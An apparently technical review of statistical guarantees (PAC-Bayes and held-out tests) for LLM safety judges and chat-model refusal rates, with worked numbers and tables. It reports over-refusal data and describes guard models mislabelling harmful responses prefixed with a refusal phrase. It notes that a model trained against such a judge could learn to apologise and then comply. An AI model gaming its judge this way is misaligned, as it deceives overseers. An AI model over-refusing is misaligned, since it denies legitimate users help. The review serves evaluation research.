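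On BeaverTails, a better bound would barely lower the limit. The limit for Qwen3Guard 8B is 16.9% mainly because the judge gets about 16% of the labels wrong, and more examples of the same kind would not bring the limit much below 16%. A limit is tight if it is close to the true error rate, even when that rate is high. For refusals, a developer would want a limit of perhaps 1%, which requires both a short file and a model that almost never errs on the sample.

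The choice of formula affected the tightness of the bounds less than the length of the file did. The older square-root bounds were about 1.5 percentage points looser on average than the binary form. The gap is small because these judges' error rates are too high for the binary form to help much.

The paper also certifies the judges' probabilities using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives to a label and the outcome (1 or 0). A judge that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25. LoRA-GT's limits on BeaverTails are well below that, at 0.129 to 0.160. On Egida they are 0.307 to 0.337, so the certificate does not rule out that the judge's probabilities are worse than always giving 50%. The Egida test scores, 0.118 to 0.141, suggest that they are much better, but 792 examples are too few to prove this with the paper's method.

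### What the short files cost in accuracy

In every comparison, LoRA-GT gave the tightest certificate, but ordinary LoRA made the fewest test errors. On BeaverTails, the judges' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher with LoRA-GT than with LoRA. The difference was 3 to 9 points on Egida and on OpenAI Moderation. These gaps slightly overstate LoRA's advantage, because the paper reports the LoRA setting with the lowest test error but the LoRA-GT setting chosen by its certificate.

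Lamb and colleagues describe the increase in error as generally slight. That is fair for Qwen3Guard 8B on BeaverTails, where errors rose from 14.1% to 16.2%, but harder to accept for Llama Guard 3 1B on Aegis, where they rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. The error on Aegis had already reached 26.8% before the rounding that shortens the file further, so most of the increase came from training so few numbers.

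This makes the certificate a poor guide for developers choosing which judge to deploy. On Egida, Qwen3Guard 0.6B with LoRA got 8.7% of the test examples wrong and has no useful PAC-Bayes guarantee. With LoRA-GT, it got 16.8% wrong and has a PAC-Bayes error bound of 36.7%. A developer who cares most about catching harmful responses would probably choose the LoRA version and look for another way to bound its error.

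The paper's detailed tables omit the judges' results without fine-tuning, which would also be useful. If the prior puts all its weight on the original judge, the KL divergence for that judge is zero. On Egida, its limit would then be below 36%, better than any in the table, as long as it erred on less than about 30% of the certification sample. Judges built for this kind of work might well have error rates that low. If so, fine-tuning would have worsened the guarantee even if it improved the judge.

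### File length and model size

The certificates depend far more on the adaptor than on the judge's size, even though the largest judge is more than ten times the size of the smallest. On Egida, the limit is 36.7% for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 36.0% for the largest. Switching the smallest from LoRA-GT to LoRA-XS raises its limit to 99.1%. In 39 of the 40 combinations of judge, dataset and loss, ranking the adaptors by file length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate. Lamb and colleagues found that LoRA-GT's design was also ahead on Nemotron 4B, a sixth judge from a third family.

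This result follows partly from the method. The formula depends on file length but not on the size of the frozen model, so on a small dataset a shorter file almost has to give a tighter bound. The experiments also show that the judges still worked when training could change only a few dozen numbers. If their errors had risen to 40%, the short files would not have given a useful bound.

Model size can still affect the bound through the error rate. On Aegis, the bound for Llama Guard 3 is 32.2% with 1 billion parameters and 23.5% with 8 billion, because the larger model makes fewer mistakes. The experiments include no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and every judge had learned to recognise harm before the certified fine-tuning began. Eighty bits were enough to adjust that existing skill, but these results do not show whether eighty bits could teach a model to refuse.

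### From overall error to missed harm

A judge can err by calling an unsafe response safe, which lets harm through, or by calling a safe response unsafe, which annoys a user. The certificates bound a single error rate that combines both mistakes, so a bound of 17% does not mean that the judge misses at most 17% of harmful responses.

To see what it does mean, let π be the share of unsafe examples in the certified distribution, *m* the missed-harm rate (the share of unsafe examples that the judge calls safe) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of safe examples that it calls unsafe). The overall error rate is then

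*R* = π*m* + (1 − π)*f*.

Since *f* cannot be negative, the missed-harm rate *m* is at most *R*/π. If the certificate puts an upper limit *B* on *R*, then *m* is at most *B*/π.

For BeaverTails we know π. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, report that 55.36% of the labels in the full dataset are "unsafe". The certificates for LoRA-GT range from 16.9% to 22.6%, so the limits on missed harm are:

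- 0.169 / 0.5536 = 31% for the best judge
- 0.226 / 0.5536 = 41% for the worst.

These numbers are calculated from the two papers and appear in neither. Under the published certificates, the best judge could still pass nearly a third of the unsafe responses as safe, or have a false-alarm rate of up to 38%. It could not reach both rates at once, because either one would use up all the permitted error.

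BeaverTails is a favourable case for bounding missed harm because more than half of its examples are unsafe. If harmful responses made up 20% of the certified distribution, an overall error bound of 16.9% would allow a judge to miss 84.5% of them. If they made up less than 16.9%, the judge could miss all of them and still satisfy the bound. Most conversations with a chat service are harmless, so a low bound on overall error for ordinary traffic could guarantee nothing about missed harm. On Egida, where the overall bounds start at 36%, the bound on missed harm would be at least 72% even if half the responses were unsafe.

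The true missed-harm rate is probably much lower than 31%, because the calculation assumes that every error is a missed harm. A developer could remove most of this slack by certifying the missed-harm rate directly, with the same theorem and adaptor file. The sample would contain only unsafe examples, of which BeaverTails has about 166,000 for certification, and the loss would be 1 whenever the judge calls one of them safe. If the best judge missed 16% of those examples, the limit would be about 17%, with the examples treated as independent. The data for this calculation exist, but the paper reports only the combined error.

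Missed harm would also distort measurements of refusals made with such a judge. If the judge missed 31% of harmful responses, a chat model that complied with 1% of harmful prompts would appear to comply with only 0.7%, not counting false alarms.

### What the BeaverTails certificate measures

The BeaverTails limits are the tightest, and they rest on labels from crowdworkers who often disagreed. Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement on whether a response was safe. The dataset keeps the separate labels, so the same response can appear once as safe and once as unsafe, and a judge that answers consistently will fail to match one of them. If two workers labelling the same response disagree 18.3% of the time, even a perfect judge would fail to match at least about 9% of the labels, which is half the disagreement rate.

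Disagreement among people probably accounts for a good deal of ordinary LoRA's 14% to 15% error rate on BeaverTails, and of LoRA-GT's 16%. Because of that disagreement, the certificate limits how often the judge will disagree with a crowdworker picked at random, which is not quite the same as how often it will be wrong about harm. Egida's majority votes are closer to a settled answer, but they cover far fewer examples.

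The full dataset has 333,963 labels but only 99,734 distinct pairs of prompt and response, drawn from 16,851 distinct prompts. Several labels for one response are not independent draws, so the bound should not count each as a separate example. By a rough recalculation, treating each of the roughly 15,000 prompts in the certification part as one data point, and averaging the judge's errors within it, would raise the best limit from 16.9% to about 20%. The increase is modest because the adaptor's file is short relative to even 15,000 data points. The limit on missed harm would rise from 31% to about 36%.

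The responses came from older models. Ji and colleagues generated the BeaverTails responses with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that often complied with harmful requests, using a high sampling temperature for the first 30,000 pairs to get more varied answers. The Aegis responses came from Mistral-7B-v0.1. A current chat model refuses far more often, and when it does comply, its answer may be longer and more competent than any in these datasets. The judge's error rate on such answers could be higher or lower.

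Lamb and colleagues exclude such changes from their guarantee. Even the Egida certificate covers only the mixture of ten chat models and does not transfer to any one of them. Certifying the same judge for a new chat model requires a single pass over a sample of that model's responses, which takes little computing time. But people have to label the sample first, and labelling BeaverTails took more than 70 crowdworkers.

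## Can the same bound be put on a chat model's own refusals?

In principle, the same bound can be put on a chat model's refusals, because the theorem needs only a change of loss function. But a chat model samples its responses, so a prompt has no single loss, and somebody has to decide which responses count as refusals. Recent work on mathematics and programming has solved the sampling problem. Recognising refusals is harder, and mistakes in recognising them can raise the upper limit on the true non-refusal rate by more than the bound's own margin does.

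### One prompt, many responses

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so part of the variation concerns prompts whose harmfulness is disputed. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences on the graphics processors and to noise in the judge.

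Responses to jailbreak prompts are even less consistent. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) drew 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts. For 2,607 prompts, none of the responses were harmful, and for 5, all of them were. The other 2,388 prompts got a mix of harmful and harmless responses.

The non-refusal rate is therefore an average over both prompts and responses. One response per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of this average, although it gives little information about the rate for any single prompt.

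The difficulty is that the proof compares many candidate models on one sample from one distribution, but if each model generates its own random responses, each has its own distribution of responses. The randomness therefore has to come from a source shared by all the models.

### Turning sampled text into a fixed function

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Ordinary sampling divides the scores by the temperature, converts them into probabilities and draws a token. The trick reaches the same result in another way:

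1. For every token, draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution, for example by computing −ln(−ln *U*) with *U* uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Add it to the token's score divided by the temperature.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

Suppose a response can start only with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to compliance, and the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. At temperature 1, the score for "I" is then higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. "Sure" is chosen only if its random number exceeds the one for "I" by more than that gap, which happens exactly 10% of the time.

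The random numbers do not depend on the model, so we can imagine drawing all of them, for every token at every step, before training starts. The response is then a deterministic function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights. A data point becomes a prompt together with its random numbers, and the usual theorem applies. The developer can still sample in the ordinary way, because both procedures give each response the same probability.

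For tasks that the model either solves or fails, the bound of Zhu and colleagues is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√*a*) √( (*b* ln 2 + 2 ln *b* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*) )

where *n* is the number of tasks, *a* the number of responses per task and *b* the adaptor's description length in bits. The 1 in the first bracket accounts for the random choice of tasks, and 1/√*a* accounts for the random responses. With 64 responses per task, the second part adds only an eighth to the penalty. Further sampling barely helps, whereas more tasks or a shorter file would.

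### What Zhu and colleagues trained

Their models learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on code. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, with four billion parameters. Training a tiny adaptor directly by reinforcement learning worked poorly, so they trained in stages:

1. **Teacher.** They trained an ordinary LoRA adaptor of rank 64 with reinforcement learning.
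2. **Distillation.** A student copy of the base model, with a TinyLoRA adaptor of 3,984 numbers, generated its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided a training signal for every token.
3. **Quantisation.** They rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

The teacher can be any size, because the bound depends on the student's file size, not the teacher's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy with files 14,796 times smaller on average. Without distillation, the guaranteed accuracy fell by an average of 15 percentage points. An ordinary LoRA adaptor on the same base model gave vacuous bounds even at rank 1.

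The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The last column below shows the result of their formula for each domain, including a 2.2-point allowance for measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 tasks.

| Domain | Training tasks | Description length (bits) | Gap between accuracy and guarantee (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
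| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.4 |
| Text-to-SQL (writing database queries) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These results depend on very large collections of tasks. Each stage of training ran for 200 steps of 64 tasks, so the teacher and student each trained on at most 12,800 tasks. The remaining tasks also count under the theorem because they came from the same source. With only 12,800 tasks, the penalty for the programming adaptor would have been about 34 points. Safety developers are more likely to have ten thousand harmful prompts than half a million.

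### From correct answers to refusals

None of the four domains concerned safety. The method can be applied to refusals by setting the reward to 1 when the model refuses a harmful prompt and 0 when it complies. The calculations below are derived from the published theorems, and nobody has yet tested them on a real model.

Suppose a model refuses every time when tested on 10,000 independent harmful prompts, with 64 responses to each. If its adaptor takes 500 bits, Zhu and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 15.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so it guarantees a refusal rate of only about 85%. Their design would need roughly 500 bits if it used one number, instead of 16, for each of the 249 weight matrices it adapts.

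The Seeger–Langford bound gives a much tighter limit, even with one response per prompt. The KL divergence is at most 357 nats and the confidence term is 8, which together come to at most 0.0365 nats per prompt. This limits the non-refusal rate to 1 − e^(−0.0365), or 3.6%, so the guaranteed refusal rate is about 96%.

| Description length (bits) | Guaranteed refusals, square-root form | Guaranteed refusals, binary form |
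|---|---|---|
| 80 | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 84.8% | 96.4% |
| 3,426 (shortest file in Zhu and colleagues) | 61.1% | 78.7% |
| 7,987 (longest file) | 40.7% | 57.4% |

Most of the difference comes from how each form treats a perfect score. A model with a true non-refusal rate *p* refuses all *n* independent prompts with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, which is about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Ruling that model out with *B* nats requires this probability to fall to e^(−*B*), so *p* must be about *B*/*n*. The square-root form relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the larger random variation of a model that fails half the time. It gives a weaker bound on the same probability, e^(−2*np*²), so *p* must reach √(*B*/(2*n*)). With *B*/*n* at 0.036, *B*/*n* gives 3.6% and the square-root expression gives 13.5%. The remaining 1.7 points of the square-root penalty come from its separate allowance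 for random responses.

The binary form doesn't need that allowance, even with 64 responses per prompt. The developer can use the fraction of the 64 responses that comply as the prompt's loss, since this also lies between 0 and 1. If every response is a refusal, the limit is still 3.6%. Sampling more responses per prompt makes the measured rate less noisy, but it doesn't replace testing more prompts.

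A perfect score may be too much to expect from such a small adaptor. If a 500-bit student kept 97% of a perfect teacher's refusals, its limit would rise from 3.6% to about 10%. If it kept 84%, the limit would be about 27%. Refusing may be easier to compress than solving mathematics problems, but this is an untested guess. Even with a perfect score, a 1% limit would require about 36,000 prompts with a 500-bit adaptor and about 240,000 with a 3,426-bit one.

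### Why full-parameter training has no comparable result

Developers of the largest models can update all the weights during safety training, and no compact file describes such a change. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters and compresses the change to one bit per thousand weights. The file would still contain 100 million bits, or 69 million nats. Even if the model refused all of a million harmful prompts, the file would contain 69 nats per prompt, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be almost exactly 100%.

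Refusal may need a much simpler change to the weights than full training makes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, fine-tuned reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe as updating every weight did. When they updated every weight of the largest model, the change in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, which means it was spread over many directions. They suspect that most of these directions were unnecessary, and that the extra directions explain why full training damaged the model's reasoning.

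This makes a compact refusal adaptor more plausible, but even a rank-1 adaptor would need far more than 500 bits. If it were applied to just one matrix in each of 16 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it would have about 300,000 trainable parameters. At 2 bits each, these would add 42 nats per prompt with 10,000 prompts. The experiments also left out jailbreaks, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman think other defences should handle.

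Safety training at large developers also has several stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. If both stages use the certification prompts, the file has to describe their combined change.

A developer could distil the fully trained model's refusals into a tiny adaptor on an earlier version, but would then have to deploy that adapted version instead of the fully trained model. Zhu and colleagues tested no model larger than four billion parameters, and they note that nobody has shown the necessary compression at the scale of leading models without a loss of performance.

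Guo proposes counting an adaptation as "certified safe" once its token-level bound is below 1. Meeting this threshold would not certify the model's refusals, because, as explained earlier, a token-level bound does not limit compliance.

### The model that refuses everything

A model that refuses everything has a non-refusal rate of zero. Fine-tuning can bring a model much closer to refusing everything, as Gupta and colleagues found when they trained two Llama models on the harmful prompts that each had answered most often.

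The table shows the share of harmful jailbreak prompts that each model answered harmfully and the share of harmless prompts that it refused. The ranges cover two test sets. The jailbreak-like harmless prompts use role-play and similar framings but contain no dangerous request. Half of the examples in the mixed training were prompts of this kind with helpful answers.

| Model and training | Harmful prompts answered | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
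|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.5% | 20.2–22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 80.4–83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0–51.2% | 14.3% |
| 3B, before | 20.1% | 14.3–21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 90.0–94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2–72.5% | 19.0% |

For both models, the training that would give the best certificate on harmful prompts also produced the least useful model. The increase in refusals came mainly from the harmful examples, since the same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts had a much smaller effect.

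*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to cues that a model learns in safety training. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to either kind of wording. The wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on responses that opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, and another on the reasons alone. On two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the version trained with the apology answered 39% and 41% of the prompts, while the version trained without it answered 71% and 60%. Both complied with 2% of the prompts in one harmful set, so a certificate based on that set could not have distinguished them.

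The developer can also limit over-refusal by computing a second bound on harmless prompts, with a loss of 1 whenever the model refuses. The adaptor's file stays the same. To keep 95% confidence in both limits together, the developer allows each a 2.5% chance of error, which adds only 0.7 nats to each bound. If a 500-bit adaptor matched the mixed 8B model on 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 ordinary harmless ones, the limits would be about 13% for non-refusal and 25% for over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues used ordinary LoRA, so their models would get no useful limit on either.

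The developer also has to choose which harmless prompts to use. The mixed 8B model refused 14% of the ordinary ones but about half of those that resembled jailbreaks. A bound on everyday requests would therefore greatly understate how often the model refuses novelists, security researchers and others whose legitimate prompts look suspicious.

### What the judge counts as a refusal

Answers in mathematics and code can be checked directly, but somebody has to read a response to decide whether it is a refusal. With hundreds of thousands of responses, the judge is usually another model. The theorem then bounds how often the judge will report compliance on new prompts. The true non-refusal rate can exceed that bound by as much as the share of responses in which the model complies but the judge records a refusal. If we know only the judge's overall error rate, we have to add all of it to the bound.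 A judge that is wrong about 5% of the responses would raise a bound of 3.6% to 8.6%. The tightest certificate for a judge in the work by Lamb and colleagues, an error rate of at most 16.9%, would raise it to 20.5%.

Errors of this size are realistic. Larsen had two judges label the responses of two models using the same three categories, and the judges agreed 89.1% of the time. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so one of them has an error rate of at least 5.4%, which is more than the limit in the 500-bit example.

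Measures of refusal disagree partly because they define refusal differently. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts, first by searching for typical refusal phrases and then by using Llama Guard 3 to classify each response as safe or unsafe. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 responses, or 10.6%. In 92% of those cases, the response contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. The choice of definition alone changed the measured refusal rate by nearly ten percentage points. The gap might be smaller for a normal chat model, because many of the responses came from models whose safety training the researchers had deliberately undone.

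These in-between responses include warnings, vague generalities and changes of subject. The models that Kim and Kim trained on reasons alone often refuse by explaining that a request is illegal and dangerous, without saying that they will not help. A search for refusal phrases would count this as compliance. A certificate has to state how such responses are counted, and the developer must fix that rule before looking at the results.

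Whether a model refused or complied may also be the wrong question for newer models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an approach Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions, which focuses on the safety of the output instead of the user's apparent intent. In their example, a user asks a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused when the same request sounded malicious. GPT-5 withheld the operational details and offered general safety guidance. In training, its reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1.

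The theorem can handle the safety score, since one minus the score is a valid loss. The certificate would bound the average severity of violations, which is arguably closer to what matters than the number of refusals. But an average of 0.01 could mean that one response in a hundred is a severe violation, or that every response is a very slight one, so a developer would probably want a separate bound on severe violations. Multiplying safety by helpfulness discourages blanket refusal in training, but a bound on the product would not show which of the two was low.

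Judges can also make systematic mistakes. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short refusal phrase into harmful responses that nine guard models had already labelled, leaving the harmful content unchanged. The guards then changed their verdict from harmful to safe for between a few percent and more than a third of the responses, depending on the guard. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the families that Lamb and colleagues certified, were among those affected. The likely cause is the training data. In one widely used dataset, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts is labelled "harmful", so a guard can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety.

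This weakness is especially serious if the same judge provides the reward in training. The model could learn to apologise first and help afterwards, and the judge would count those responses as refusals on both training and new prompts. The bound would then hold for the non-refusal rate measured by the judge, while the true rate was far above it. Gupta and colleagues use a majority vote among several judges to detect harmful answers, but this helps less when the judges make the same mistakes.

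### Correcting for the judge

If people label some of the responses, the developer can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use two rates. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures that the judge reports, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly reports as failures. If the true failure rate is *R*, the judge will report failures at a rate of

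FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *R*.

To test whether *R* is below a chosen threshold, they convert the threshold with this formula, then lower it to allow for the uncertainty in both estimated rates. The test covers a fixed model and has no PAC-Bayes term, but the same conversion applies to a bound on the judge's reports.

The method works best when failures are common. One of their examples tests for a failure rate below 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. A 1% threshold is much more demanding. Suppose the judge catches 90% of compliances and wrongly flags 2% of refusals as compliances. A model with a true non-refusal rate of 1% would then have a measured rate of 2.9%, and a model that never complies would have a measured rate of 2%. With 10,000 judge labels and human labels for 1,000 refusals and 100 compliances, the formula requires a measured rate below about 2.1%, so even a model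 that never complies would pass only about 60% of the time.

The developer cannot avoid this work by using error rates measured on another model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the outputs it evaluates, so rates measured on one AI agent do not generally hold for another. The human labels should therefore come from the certified model's own responses, but a well-trained model rarely complies. If the true compliance rate is 1%, a random sample of 10,000 responses contains about 100 compliant ones. People would have to read all 10,000 to find them, because the ones that matter most are those the judge missed.

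## Would a plain held-out test give a better guarantee?

A held-out test usually gives a better guarantee for a chat model's refusals than a PAC-Bayes bound does. The developer keeps some harmful prompts out of training, then counts how many of them the finished model complies with. This count gives an upper bound on the model's compliance rate. That bound can be lower than a PAC-Bayes bound even with far fewer prompts, and the test works for a model of any size. PAC-Bayes bounds still have an advantage when labelled examples are very scarce, or when the developer has already used every prompt to train or choose the model.

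### The exact limit

Suppose the developer finishes the model, draws *n* fresh prompts independently from the certified distribution, and finds that the model complies with *k* of them. If the true non-refusal rate were *p*, the probability of seeing *k* compliances or fewer would be

Σ C(*n*,*i*) *p*^*i* (1−*p*)^(*n*−*i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *k*.

This probability falls as *p* rises. We rule out every *p* that makes it smaller than δ, and the largest remaining *p* is the upper limit. The limit is too low only if we have ruled out the true rate, which requires the count to fall in the lowest 5% of the distribution that the true rate produces. The chance of that is at most 5%. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934.

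If the model never complies, the sum reduces to (1−*p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to δ gives *p* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*), which is at most ln(1/δ)/*n*. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

In the running example, an 80-bit adaptor that refused all 10,000 training prompts had a PAC-Bayes limit of 0.7%. A test on 1,000 fresh prompts, all refused, gives a limit of 0.3%. The table shows how many fresh prompts, all refused, would match each PAC-Bayes limit calculated earlier.

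| Description length (bits) | Limit from 10,000 training prompts | Fresh prompts that give the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.7% | 420 |
| 500 | 3.6% | 82 |
| 2,568 | 16.5% | 17 |
| 810,384 (ordinary LoRA) | 100% | 1 |

A single fresh prompt gives a limit of 95%, which is useless but still lower than the limit for ordinary LoRA.

The exact calculation matters because refusal failures are rare. Many people add two standard deviations to the measured rate, but Langford (2005) points out in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that this gives an interval of zero width when a test finds no errors. Ten refused prompts would then "certify" a non-refusal rate of exactly 0%. Hoeffding's inequality is valid but loose here. With 10 compliances in 1,000 prompts, it gives a limit of 4.9%, while the exact limit is 1.7%.

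### Sample sizes for small risks

The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the target rate. The last column gives the equivalent for the 80-bit adaptor, assuming it refuses every training prompt.

| Target limit | Fresh prompts, no compliances | Fresh prompts, one compliance | Fresh prompts, five compliances | Training prompts, 80-bit adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 | 7,100 |
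| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 | 72,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10.5 million | 75 million |

A developer could collect 3,000 harmful prompts without much trouble. Testing on three million would be much harder, since that is nearly 180 times the number of distinct prompts in BeaverTails, and someone would have to judge all the responses.

These are minimum sizes, and a good model can fail such a test by bad luck. With 300 prompts and a 1% target, a model fails if it complies even once. A model whose true compliance rate is 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer who expects a few compliances should therefore plan for a larger test from the start.

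### Any model of any size

The formula depends only on *n*, *k* and δ, not on the number of parameters or the length of any file, so the developer can update every weight, run several stages of training and deploy the model at full precision. The limit therefore applies even to the largest chat models, for which no useful PAC-Bayes bound exists. An outside evaluator could compute it without seeing the weights, by sending prompts to the service and counting how many it complies with. The limit would then cover the whole service, including any filters around the model.

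Zhu and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning shows how much tighter a guarantee from a held-out test can be. Their guarantee for programming was 7.7 percentage points below the accuracy they measured on a sample of 4,096 tasks. If those tasks had played no part in training or choosing the model, Hoeffding's inequality alone would have given a guarantee about 2 points below the measured accuracy.

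### The case for PAC-Bayes

The main argument for PAC-Bayes is that the developer can use every labelled example for both training and certification. Safety datasets are often small, and holding out part of one for testing may produce a worse model. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the held-out examples as well could have taken the model from random guessing to no errors.

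This argument is stronger for judges than for refusals. Training a judge requires a correct label for each example, and those labels can be reused to count its errors. For refusals, the developer has to judge the finished model's responses, whether the prompts come from the training set or a held-out set. So although PAC-Bayes saves prompts, a certificate based on 10,000 training prompts requires 10,000 new judgements, compared with 1,000 for the held-out test in the example.

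A PAC-Bayes bound also remains valid when the developer uses the certification sample to pick the best candidate, whereas a held-out limit holds only if the developer fixed the model before looking at the test results.

PAC-Bayes bounds also help explain why a model generalises. Lamb and colleagues point out that a held-out bound gives a 1,000-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor the same guarantee if their held-out errors are equal, so it cannot show any link between simplicity and generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes a validation set as a "post hoc measurement" that provides little insight into why an algorithm works.

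That matters to a researcher, but a developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs the measurement. The explanation is also limited, because in the judge experiments the longest adaptors made the fewest errors on new examples. File length therefore explained the size of the certificates much better than it explained the judges' actual error rates.

### The comparison on safety judges

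Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data, computed a bound from the held-out part, and compared it with the PAC-Bayes certificate from the full training set.

| Dataset | Certification examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | PAC-Bayes tighter by up to 27 points; held-out bound tighter from about 10% held out |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | PAC-Bayes tighter by up to 24 points; held-out bound tighter from about 10% held out |
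| Aegis | 28,984 | Held-out bound tighter from about 1% held out |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | The two bounds within 3 points of each other |

PAC-Bayes's lead was largest where the held-out set was tiny. One per cent of Egida is only 8 examples, too few for any method to establish much. At the crossover points, the held-out sets contained roughly 80 examples for Egida, 130 for OpenAI Moderation and 290 for Aegis. Similarly, in the refusal example, if the model never complies, the held-out limit falls below the 80-bit PAC-Bayes limit once the developer holds out about 4% of the prompts.

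The comparison is slightly unfair to held-out tests, because Lamb and colleagues computed the held-out bounds from the binary KL divergence instead of the exact binomial sum. For 13 errors in 79 examples, the KL method gives an upper limit of 28% on the error rate, and the exact method gives 25%.

Held-out tests can also certify judges for which the PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous. On Egida, Qwen3Guard 0.6B with ordinary LoRA got 17 of the 196 test examples wrong. The exact upper limit on its error rate is about 13%, or about 15% after correcting for choosing the best of perhaps six LoRA settings on the same test set. The PAC-Bayes limit for the same judge with LoRA-GT was 36.7%. So 196 test examples can support a much stronger guarantee, for a better judge, than 792 training examples did.

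Choosing a model by its certificate can also result in a higher test error. Lamb and colleagues chose among nine LoRA-GT settings for Llama Guard 3 1B, once by the tightest certificate and once by the error on a 10% validation split. On Egida, the judge chosen by certificate had a test error of 20.4% and a PAC-Bayes limit of 39.4%, while the judge chosen by validation error had a test error of 16.8% and a limit of 56.8%. Averaged over the four datasets, the difference in test error was less than one percentage point, so the choice of method mattered mostly when data were scarce.

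### How tight could a training-set bound be?

Better mathematics can do little to close the gap without new information about the model or the data. Langford studies the simpler bound for single models described earlier, which divides the permitted error δ among the candidates. This bound uses the same binomial calculation as the held-out test, with δ replaced by δ*P(h)*, and it reduces to the held-out limit when the prior puts all its probability on one model.

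Langford proves that this bound is nearly as tight as possible in the worst case. For any prior, there is a learning problem on which the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², or 4.75% when δ is 5%. A much tighter formula that used only the same inputs would therefore fail too often on that problem. In that problem, the candidates err independently, whereas real fine-tuned models tend to fail on the same prompts. A bound that used this overlap could be tighter. If all the candidates behaved identically, the held-out formula would apply to the training set too.

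Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, examined a general theorem that includes most of the well-known PAC-Bayes bounds. They showed that even when the posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence between them is zero, the best bound from this theorem can at most match the Chernoff bound for a test set. The Chernoff bound, which uses the binary KL divergence with ln(1/δ), is looser than the exact binomial limit whenever the test finds errors. With 10 compliances in 1,000 prompts, the Chernoff bound is 2.0% and the exact limit is 1.7%. With no compliances, the two are equal, so nearly all of the PAC-Bayes disadvantage comes from the KL divergence between posterior and prior.

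They also tested the case where PAC-Bayes should do best, with only 30 to 60 examples per problem. The tasks were artificial two-class problems with a single number as input. For each bound, they trained a separate learning method to make that bound as small as possible. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bounds, but the tightest bound was an exact binomial one that used 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing.

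But the model with that bound had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes model, which was trained with the same split but could learn from all the data. With so few examples, a developer may have to choose between a better guarantee and a better model. Holding out 1,000 of 10,000 harmful prompts probably makes little difference to the model.

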